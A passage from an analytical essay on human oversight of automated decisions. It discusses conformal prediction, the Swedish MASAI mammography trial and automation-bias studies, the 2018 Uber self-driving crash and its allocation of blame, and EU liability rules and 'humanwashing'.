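According to Sterz and colleagues, studies have found no consistent benefit from training people or from showing them how confident the software is. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and others, in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased system. This gives some reason to teach overseers about stereotypes, although people who already know about them may differ from people who have just been taught. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite two field experiments on recruitment in technology, in which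 AI helped to narrow the gap between women and men, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs about them. In those experiments the software improved on people's judgment, while oversight rules usually assume the reverse.

A more promising approach is to change which decisions reach the person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a certain probability, such as 95 per cent. The software decides alone when the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses when it contains several. Researchers have shown that, for certain tasks, people and software are more accurate together when the person can choose only from the set.

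A town hall might use such software to sort letters among twelve departments. Most letters go straight to the right office. For a complaint about a pothole in a car park, the software offers "roads" and "parking", and a clerk reads the letter and picks one. She can no longer send it to the cemetery office by mistake, and she can't introduce errors in the easy cases because she never sees them. This lowers *f* in the formula, but nobody corrects the software when it is confident and wrong.

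The method is less useful for loans and jobs. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the banker learns from a set containing both only that the case is difficult. That may still help him decide where to spend his time. But the guarantee applies to all cases together, so software can meet it and still fail far more often for a small group. If the software is confident in those wrong answers, no person will review them.

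### Errors that cost more, or fall on one group

The formula treats every mistake as equally bad. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may lose the flat she was about to buy, while a loan that should have been refused may cost the bank a few hundred euros, or may ruin a borrower who cannot repay. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors. In the example where the clerk corrected 25 mistakes and created 38, he did more good than harm if the mistakes he corrected were, on average, more than about one and a half times as serious as those he made. Review can also do more harm than good even if it reduces the number of errors.

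A lower error rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have foreign surnames. The software is wrong about 5 of them and about 45 of the other 900, so the error rate is 5 per cent for both groups. The clerk corrects 25 mistakes, all of them for applicants with familiar surnames, and wrongly refuses 19 applicants with foreign ones. The total falls from 50 to 44, just as before, and the bank can truthfully report that human review has reduced errors. But the error rate has fallen to 2.2 per cent for applicants with familiar surnames and risen to 24 per cent for those with foreign ones.

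The calculation also depends on knowing which decisions were wrong. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. In hiring, people can disagree about what the right outcome was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an employer's overseer is bound by the software provider's interpretation of fairness. If the provider thinks fairness means ignoring gender and the overseer thinks it means interviewing equal numbers of men and women, each will count as errors some decisions the other considers correct. An organisation therefore has to define a fair decision before it can measure whether oversight makes decisions fairer.

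This is a good argument for the guidance that the interviewed professionals wanted. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations provide it and give overseers feedback on their performance and biases. Their most important proposal is to monitor final decisions, after people have intervened, because testing the software alone would miss the clerk who refuses people with foreign surnames. The bank in the example would discover the problem by comparing final error rates by group or, where it cannot tell which refusals were wrong, by having a second person reassess a sample of files with the names removed.

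They also propose reviewing decisions to override the software. An employer can draw the sample for review from all decisions, so that it does not discourage overrides as the Polish ministry did.

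## Breast cancer screening: when less human review may serve people better

Mistakes are easier to identify in breast screening than in hiring, where an employer often cannot tell which decisions were wrong. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms before the next screening appointment. Researchers can therefore test the assumption that more human review makes patients safer or, at worst, wastes a little time. People who call for human control seldom examine this assumption.

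### Two radiologists for each scan

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Germany the two readers work independently, while in Sweden's Skåne region the second reader can see what the first concluded.

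The second reader finds few cancers that the first one missed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. The work is also monotonous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an article on the German programme, describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. This is close to the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

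Even two readers miss some cancers. Cancers that appear between a clear screening and the next one are called interval cancers, and they generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. When researchers look back at the earlier mammograms, about 20 to 30 per cent show highly suspicious signs.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total.

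The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but had to read the scan before turning on the marks. They were instructed to recall women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the alarm was obviously false. The same sixteen radiologists worked on both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

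The researchers expected and wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They were trying to make good use of the same tendency that produces automation bias. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare among low-scoring scans should hesitate to recall a healthy woman, and one who sees a score of 10 should hesitate to dismiss a faint shadow.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. The figures for interval cancers come from the trial's final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), in *The Lancet*.

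| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some would never have caused problems. But 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Detection of the low-grade early type that doctors are most likely to overtreat did not increase.

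The interval cancers show whether the single reader missed anything. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, because the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20 per cent more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better. Gommers and colleagues also calculated that screening caught 80.5 per cent of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths, so nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

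MASAI removed the second reader for most scans and also gave the remaining reader software. The trial had no third group in which two readers used the software on every scan, and such a group might have found still more cancers. An earlier analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women allows a rough estimate of what the second reader would have added. Among the 36,815 scans that scored 1 to 9, the single reader found 36 cancers, about one per 1,000, compared with five per 1,000 in the group without AI. If the extra cancers that a second reader finds become rarer in the same proportion, finding one more would take between 11,000 and 12,000 more readings. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is almost six weeks of full-time work for a radiologist.

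### What a second reader would cost other patients

If a law required two radiologists to read every scan, whatever its score, they would have to do about 48,000 more readings, or some 970 hours of work, for a group as large as the one that had AI support. Almost all of those scans would be normal, and radiologists could not spend the same hours on biopsies or on examining women already recalled. A woman with a lump could then wait three weeks longer for her biopsy because of a safeguard that hardly ever helps anyone.

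Koulu objected that a demand for human control might be unreasonable because of what it requires of the overseer. The objection here is that even if the overseer could do everything the law requires, the demand would still be unreasonable because it would leave patients worse off.

The objection depends on what the hospital does with the time saved. If it dismisses a radiologist, or spends the savings on the software licence, the woman with the lump waits just as long. The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted readings but did not measure hours, and low-scoring scans may well be quicker to read. They are still assessing whether the method is cost-effective. But a shortage of radiologists strengthens the objection, since second readings then take up time needed for other patients.

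Extra review also causes false alarms, which make women without cancer come back for tests and wait for the results. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 440 women whose scans scored 1 to 9, and 404 of them had no cancer, which is eleven false alarms for every cancer found. Of the women recalled with a score of 10, half had cancer. Low-scoring scans accounted for only 15 per cent of the cancers found in the AI group but about two thirds of its false alarms.

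Some of those recalls were reasonable. Radiologists recalled 114 of the 440 because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. The software analyses only the image, so it would be reckless to ignore a reported symptom because of a low score.

### When the software is wrong

The radiologists in MASAI had software that was usually right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied what happens when such software is wrong. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with a suggested grade beside each scan. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

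| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, noted that the radiologists never graded the scans without suggestions, so some of the 12 scans may have been harder. Sánchez said the suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the answers.

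A British study fills the first gap and used a real product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten National Health Service readers review 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software had missed 14 of the cancers. A typical reader caught 71 per cent of these (about ten) without the software, but only 39 per cent (five or six) with it.

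However, when the software had marked something harmless, the readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39 per cent of those cases, up from 21. The software showed a score from 0 to 100 next to each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal scan on which the marks scored 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot on that scan when they worked alone, and only two did so with the software. Low scores may have reassured them, but the test had only ten readers, all of whom read without AI first, so practice may explain part of the change. Dratsch has suggested that software should show how probable its answers are, according to RSNA, the American radiology society that published his experiment.

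Two smaller experiments also suggest that experience gives some protection. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues secretly altered some of the software's grades, and six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1 per cent of the altered cases. The least experienced were the most susceptible. Heat maps showing what had influenced the software cut the figure by about half. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, false alarms made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of normal images but had no such effect on very experienced readers.

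These experiments show that human review is weakest when the software has missed a cancer, which is when patients need it most. Adding a second radiologist may not help, because one who sees the same reassuring score may make the same mistake. It would probably help more if the only reader judged the scan before seeing the score, although this would lose the influence that the Swedish researchers wanted the score to have. They mention a compromise in which radiologists see the software's output only at the consensus meeting.

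The experiments don't contradict MASAI either. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set of cases in which the software had missed more than a third of the cancers. If software misses few cancers and flags many that people would overlook, patients can gain overall even though readers become worse at catching its misses. However, some women may still have a cancer missed that the radiologist would have seen without the software.

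### Could software clear a scan alone?

A defender of human control can rightly reply that MASAI is hardly a case against it, because a radiologist read every scan. In the terms of the 2019 Guidelines, there was a human in the loop for every woman, and radiologists were indispensable for those with the highest risk scores. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the highest-risk group. If the hospital had automatically recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women for that reason alone, more than three times the 1,110 it did recall.

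The trial supports requiring one reader instead of two, but gives much less support to requiring none. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists read 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers. That is about 5,000 readings, or 100 hours, for each cancer found. Whether 100 hours of a radiologist's time is too much for one of these diagnoses depends on what else the hospital would do with that time, and people who agree on the figures may still disagree about the answer.

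In 2023 Lång and colleagues wrote of "ethical and legal uncertainties" about letting AI read scans by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that Transpara carries the CE mark, but a CE mark covers the use the manufacturer has declared, so it does not by itself show that a product may clear a scan without a radiologist. American regulators have dealt with a similar question for eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist checking the images. It detected 87.2 per cent of cases, correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of healthy patients, and met the trial's agreed targets.

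For mammograms, the right evidence would be a trial in which nobody reads the low-scoring scans of one group and researchers then count the interval cancers. MASAI cannot provide that evidence, because a person still read the scans of its low-risk women.

### Rare failures and fading skills

A trial of this size can still miss a rare failure. If a software fault hides one cancer in every 50,000 scans, there is about a one in three chance that it will never occur among 53,043 women. If it does occur, nobody will notice one more interval cancer among 82. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only major type that radiologists found less often with AI, in 31 women compared with 40 without it. The difference may be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that AI gives such cancers low scores, but they are the first place to look for a rare failure.

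Software also fails on a larger scale than people do, because a faulty update affects every scan in the region at once, while a tired radiologist's mistakes are limited to the scans she reads. MASAI tested one version of one program with one make of X-ray machine.

These are good reasons for caution, but a second reader is a poor way to address them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had been overseeing it, but as Sánchez observes, they saw one patient at a time. Continuous monitoring of the program's performance has a better chance of exposing such a fault. Lång and colleagues call for such monitoring, and plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that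 researchers can test new versions of the software on them. A hospital could also have a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring scans without seeing the scores, which would cost a small fraction of reading them all twice.

The worry about skills is harder to answer. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopies in which 19 experienced doctors began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the change to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Bainbridge predicted such a decline, though the patients or the season may explain some of it, because the study compared two three-month periods without random assignment.

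MASAI cannot show whether radiologists lose skills when they always read with AI, because the roll of a die had each radiologist reading without it in about half of all sessions. This is much like Bainbridge's advice that operators should run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Radiologists who always have the software may lose skills that those in the trial kept. A hospital could assign sessions without AI in the same way, but it would give up part of the saving.

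The trial let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read scans alone. Under double reading, a colleague reads the same scan and can catch a beginner's mistakes, so a programme that drops most second readings must also find another way to train new radiologists. The need for training may justify keeping some double reading even where it finds no more cancer.

### Who answers to the patient

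If a radiologist clears a scan and the woman develops cancer a year later, she is entitled to an explanation from someone who can be held accountable. Lång and colleagues give this as one reason to leave the final decision to a radiologist, but it is not a reason to have a second radiologist read the scan. A second reader can even make it less clear who is responsible, since each may have relied on the other.

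The person held responsible for an error also doesn't have to be the person who read the scan. Somebody chose the software and decided that scans scoring 9 would get one reader and scans scoring 10 would get two. If that limit was too high, the managers who set it should explain why, and they can do so better than a radiologist who followed the procedure. Under current law, however, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, according to Sánchez. Screening programmes that move to single reading should settle who is responsible before they begin.

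### Why a benefits decision is different

The case against the second reader relies on conditions that seldom hold in a court or a benefits office. Researchers could compare the two screening methods because they eventually learned from biopsies and the cancer registry who had cancer. No comparable test can establish whether someone deserved a shorter sentence or had a good excuse for submitting a form late. Without one, a court or office that reduces human review cannot show that people are no worse off.

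The woman and the radiologist also want the same thing, to find any cancer and to leave her alone if there is none. A jobseeker and a ministry trying to save money may want opposite things, as the Polish profiles showed. Review by someone who can overrule the ministry then has value beyond the errors it corrects. The women in MASAI could also refuse to take part, and 172 of 106,106 did, but the Polish jobseekers had no such choice.

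Most women do not expect to discuss their mammogram with the person who reads it, and would lose little if one radiologist read it instead of two. A person about to lose benefits, however, may need to be heard, as Koulu argues, and may know a fact that would change the decision. In screening, the women who mentioned a lump also had information that could change the result.

Less human review may suit some legal decisions as well as some medical ones. Granting a routine child benefit is more like reading a normal scan than judging a court case, and a human check on each grant may only delay the money. Much of medicine, though, is unlike screening. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot, but a doctor checking software's diagnosis of a puzzling illness has to think the case through again. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases and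 scored 76 per cent with the help of the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. But the cases were complete descriptions, and a real patient first has to tell somebody what is wrong, so the model's score may not be reason enough to do without doctors. If a mammogram leads to a diagnosis of cancer, the woman may have to choose between losing a breast and keeping it with weeks of radiotherapy, and no saving in radiologists' time would justify leaving her to make that choice without a doctor to talk to.

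## The 2018 Uber test-car death: what can fairly be asked of the person in control

A radiologist who reads 50 scans an hour has a little over a minute for each mammogram, but a person supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to notice and correct a mistake. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and cleared Uber.

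### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was ten at night, street lamps lit the road, and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h), just under the speed limit.

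| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
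| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

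Uber deliberately built in the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When only hard braking could prevent a crash, the software held off for a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave the operator, Vasquez, no warning when that second began, although this was when the car depended on her most. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, the car slowed only gradually, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard merely to soften the impact.

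The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's design switched these off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems used radar on the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its equipment switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation is weak evidence by itself, because the manufacturer ran it and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed track, where a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

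### What the operator was doing

Vasquez's phone streamed the show throughout the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no such use.

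The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react. Two seconds is the safer estimate because the car was coming out of a bend until 3.9 seconds before the impact, and drivers seldom look beyond their own lane there. From that point, the operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

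*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That doubt is justified, but Vasquez would have had to respond instantly only because she had not seen what was coming.

### How Uber supervised its operators

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, every test car carried two people. One watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording easier, but found that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard.

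Uber banned phones and could dismiss an operator for using one. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and received a reward for her performance.

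Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB also thought Uber had underestimated automation complacency, the tendency of people who monitor a reliable system to stop paying enough attention to it. Research on this goes back decades, including Bainbridge's work on control rooms.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes don't prove that Uber could have solved every problem in 2017, since the radar conflict took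 engineering work. But Uber needed no new technology to put a second person in each car, because it had done so until a few months before the crash.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency contributed, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency's findings of probable cause do not assign blame or legal liability.

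### The criminal cases

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so he passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office gave no further reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) points out. The decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the office wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, and that police had called the crash "entirely avoidable".

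In September 2020 prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). If she completes it, the court may reduce her felony to a misdemeanour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2020 it announced that it was selling its self-driving unit for 4 billion dollars, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

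### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. Elish stresses that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

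Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and the protection that normally prevents a stall both switched off. A stall happens when a plane flies too slowly with its nose too high, so its wings no longer produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up.

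The cockpit made his mistake harder to correct. The nose rose so far that the computer classified the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane. French investigators described several of these factors, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

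Elish adds that certification rules make this outcome likely. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, it can only count as the pilot's failure.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had implicated the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before investigators have one. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

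Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and the outcome partly supports her argument. However, Vasquez is a less sympathetic figure than the pilots, who were trying to save the plane with misleading information. She had clear information and didn't look at it. Uber's technology also drew criticism. The NTSB described its defects in detail, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests. Elish's concept fits the criminal proceedings best. There, Vasquez's own fault may have made it easier to overlook what the company had done, because nobody had to exaggerate her mistake to make it look like a full explanation.

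### When is it fair to blame the overseer?

Koulu objected that it may be unreasonable to hold the person in control responsible for the outcome. More precisely, the objection is that people should be held responsible only to the extent that they had the information, time, ability and authority to act. By this standard, responsibility is a matter of degree, and an overseer may be responsible for one part of a failure but not another.

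The software gave Vasquez almost none of the information she needed, but she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. She would have had enough time to react if she had been watching. She knew how to brake, and she had the authority to take over at any time. So it is fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road.

The safety driver could not switch on Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, remove the one-second wait or put a colleague in the passenger seat. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for those decisions, however badly she did her own job.

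Vasquez's ability is the most difficult of the four to assess. As Bainbridge warned, people are bad at watching for rare events, and the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the show was already running when the car left for the public road, so her attention did not just fade during the drive. Dozens of uneventful drives may have persuaded her that nobody needed to watch. That would help explain her choice, but she could still have left the phone in her bag.

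Her conviction does not conflict with this principle. Endangerment concerns the risk that a person creates for others, and she created that risk by not watching the road. The nine operators whom Uber retrained had broken the same rule, so it was partly luck that only she was convicted. But the law often treats people more severely when their carelessness kills someone, and this is no more unfair to her than to an ordinary driver who kills someone while looking at a phone.

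A small change to the facts makes the objection much stronger. Suppose a different operator never touches her phone. She notices a stopped school bus and looks down at the tablet to record it, as Uber has told her to. The car comes out of the bend while she is tapping the screen, and when she looks up she has one second left. Herzberg dies in the same way. This operator lacks the time to act because her employer has given her two jobs that require her to look in two directions. Anyone who blames her as much as they blame Vasquez is judging only by the result.

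### Does individual blame make people careful?

Defenders of individual responsibility reply to the fairness objection that Vasquez had agreed to do this job and accepted the pay for it. They also argue that operators would have less reason to stay attentive if they could always blame the system.

The first reply is right about her phone. She knew the rule, and nobody forced her to break it. But agreeing to a job does not mean accepting responsibility for everything that goes wrong with it. The job also changed after she took it, when Uber removed the second person from the car, who might well have objected to the television show. She could have resigned then, but few employees resign over a new staffing plan, and she may not have known how much it increased the risk.

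The second reply assumes that operators expect to be caught. Uber already threatened to dismiss anyone who used a phone, and at least 18 operators used one anyway. Nobody knows how many operators the threat deterred, but a threat works poorly when supervisors seldom watch the recordings. A criminal conviction five years after the crash can also do little to keep a bored operator watching the road. A chime that sounds when she has looked away for a few seconds gives her an immediate reason to look up.

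The argument about incentives applies to companies too. If blaming Vasquez makes other operators more careful, holding Uber responsible should make other companies more careful. An operator can only improve her own driving, while a company can change the conditions for all its operators at once, and Uber had 254 in Tempe alone. So the argument supports holding both responsible, and it counts against an arrangement in which the operator gets a criminal record and the company doesn't learn why it was cleared.

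### Who answers for an overseer's mistake in the EU

Suppose a delivery firm in the EU buys a self-driving van. An employee who monitors it from a control room misses an alert, and the van breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist may have a claim against the van's manufacturer or the delivery firm, and the employee may have to answer to the firm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, governs the claim against the manufacturer. It expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still cover older products. Under the new directive, the cyclist has to prove that the van was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can ease this burden if the technology is so complex that proof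 would be excessively difficult.

The directive is fairly favourable to overseers. The manufacturer's liability to the cyclist is not reduced because someone else, such as the employee in the control room, also made a mistake. Under the preamble, a manufacturer may have to expect a machine user's lapse of concentration. A van that is safe only if someone watches a screen closely for eight hours could therefore be defective, regardless of the manual's instructions about paying attention.

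The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the woman whose bank refused her a loan because of somebody else's phone bill. She would have to rely on data protection law and on national rules about negligence or discrimination.

Another proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. It was meant to make it easier to prove that somebody's carelessness with an AI system had caused harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. According to Wilson and colleagues, citizens' groups had complained that it protected trade secrets better than claimants, and that causation would still be very hard to prove.

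The proposal also had a gap for systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues argue that this would have encouraged companies to claim that there was a human in the loop without saying what that person did. The gap was narrower than their description suggests, because it covered only cases in which the software gave advice and a person then decided. But a bank could describe its clerk's work that way even if he signed every refusal without reading it.

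Employment law mostly determines what the overseer personally pays. In general, an employer has to compensate outsiders for damage that its employees carelessly cause at work. Whether it can recover the money from the employee depends on the country. In German labour courts, a slightly negligent employee pays nothing, an ordinarily negligent one pays a share, and a grossly negligent one usually pays most or all of it. Under these rules, the employee who missed one alert in a busy hour would probably pay little, but someone who was watching a television show could not count on that. This comes close to the fairness principle, since what the employee pays depends on how badly he behaved as well as on how much damage he caused.

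These rules limit what an employer can recover but do not protect anyone from prosecution, and they may not cover independent contractors. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, McClune (2026) claims that companies have laid off senior staff and now hire them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She gives no figures, but if the practice is common, many overseers may lack an employee's protection, even though the AI Act requires deployers to support the people who oversee high-risk systems.

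### Humanwashing

Koulu, citing Elish, notes that one reason for keeping people in control of automated systems is that liability law needs someone to hold responsible. This gives organisations a motive to name an overseer whether or not that person can do anything useful.

Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of the phrase "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They argue that the phrase blurs two meanings of "loop". In engineering, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machine, so a person inside it can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, someone who is "in the loop" is kept informed but not expected to act. A hospital could use the phrase because a nurse gets a copy of every automated decision, while patients assume she can stop one.

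The paper also discusses Green's argument that oversight policies allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "to shirk accountability for any harms that result". This is the closest it comes to the charge that organisations appoint people to deflect blame, but the paper is mainly about language and documents no case in which an organisation did this on purpose. Tempe is not a clear case either, because Uber put a person in the car to brake if needed while its software was unfinished. That person still took the criminal blame, which shows that an organisation can benefit from a moral crumple zone without planning one.

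The Tempe crash also shows the limits of correcting the vocabulary. Vasquez was in the loop in the strict engineering sense, because the car would have responded at once if she had braked. Uber could have described her role accurately and still left her alone for hours with a camera that hardly anybody checked.

Wilson and colleagues more usefully suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Uber could have found out by watching its own recordings. The same evidence would help assign blame fairly after an accident. If a hospital says a nurse reviewed an alert, it should also be able to say how many other alerts she had to review that night and whether she was allowed to stop the treatment.

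## Article 14 of the AI Act: the demand for effective human oversight

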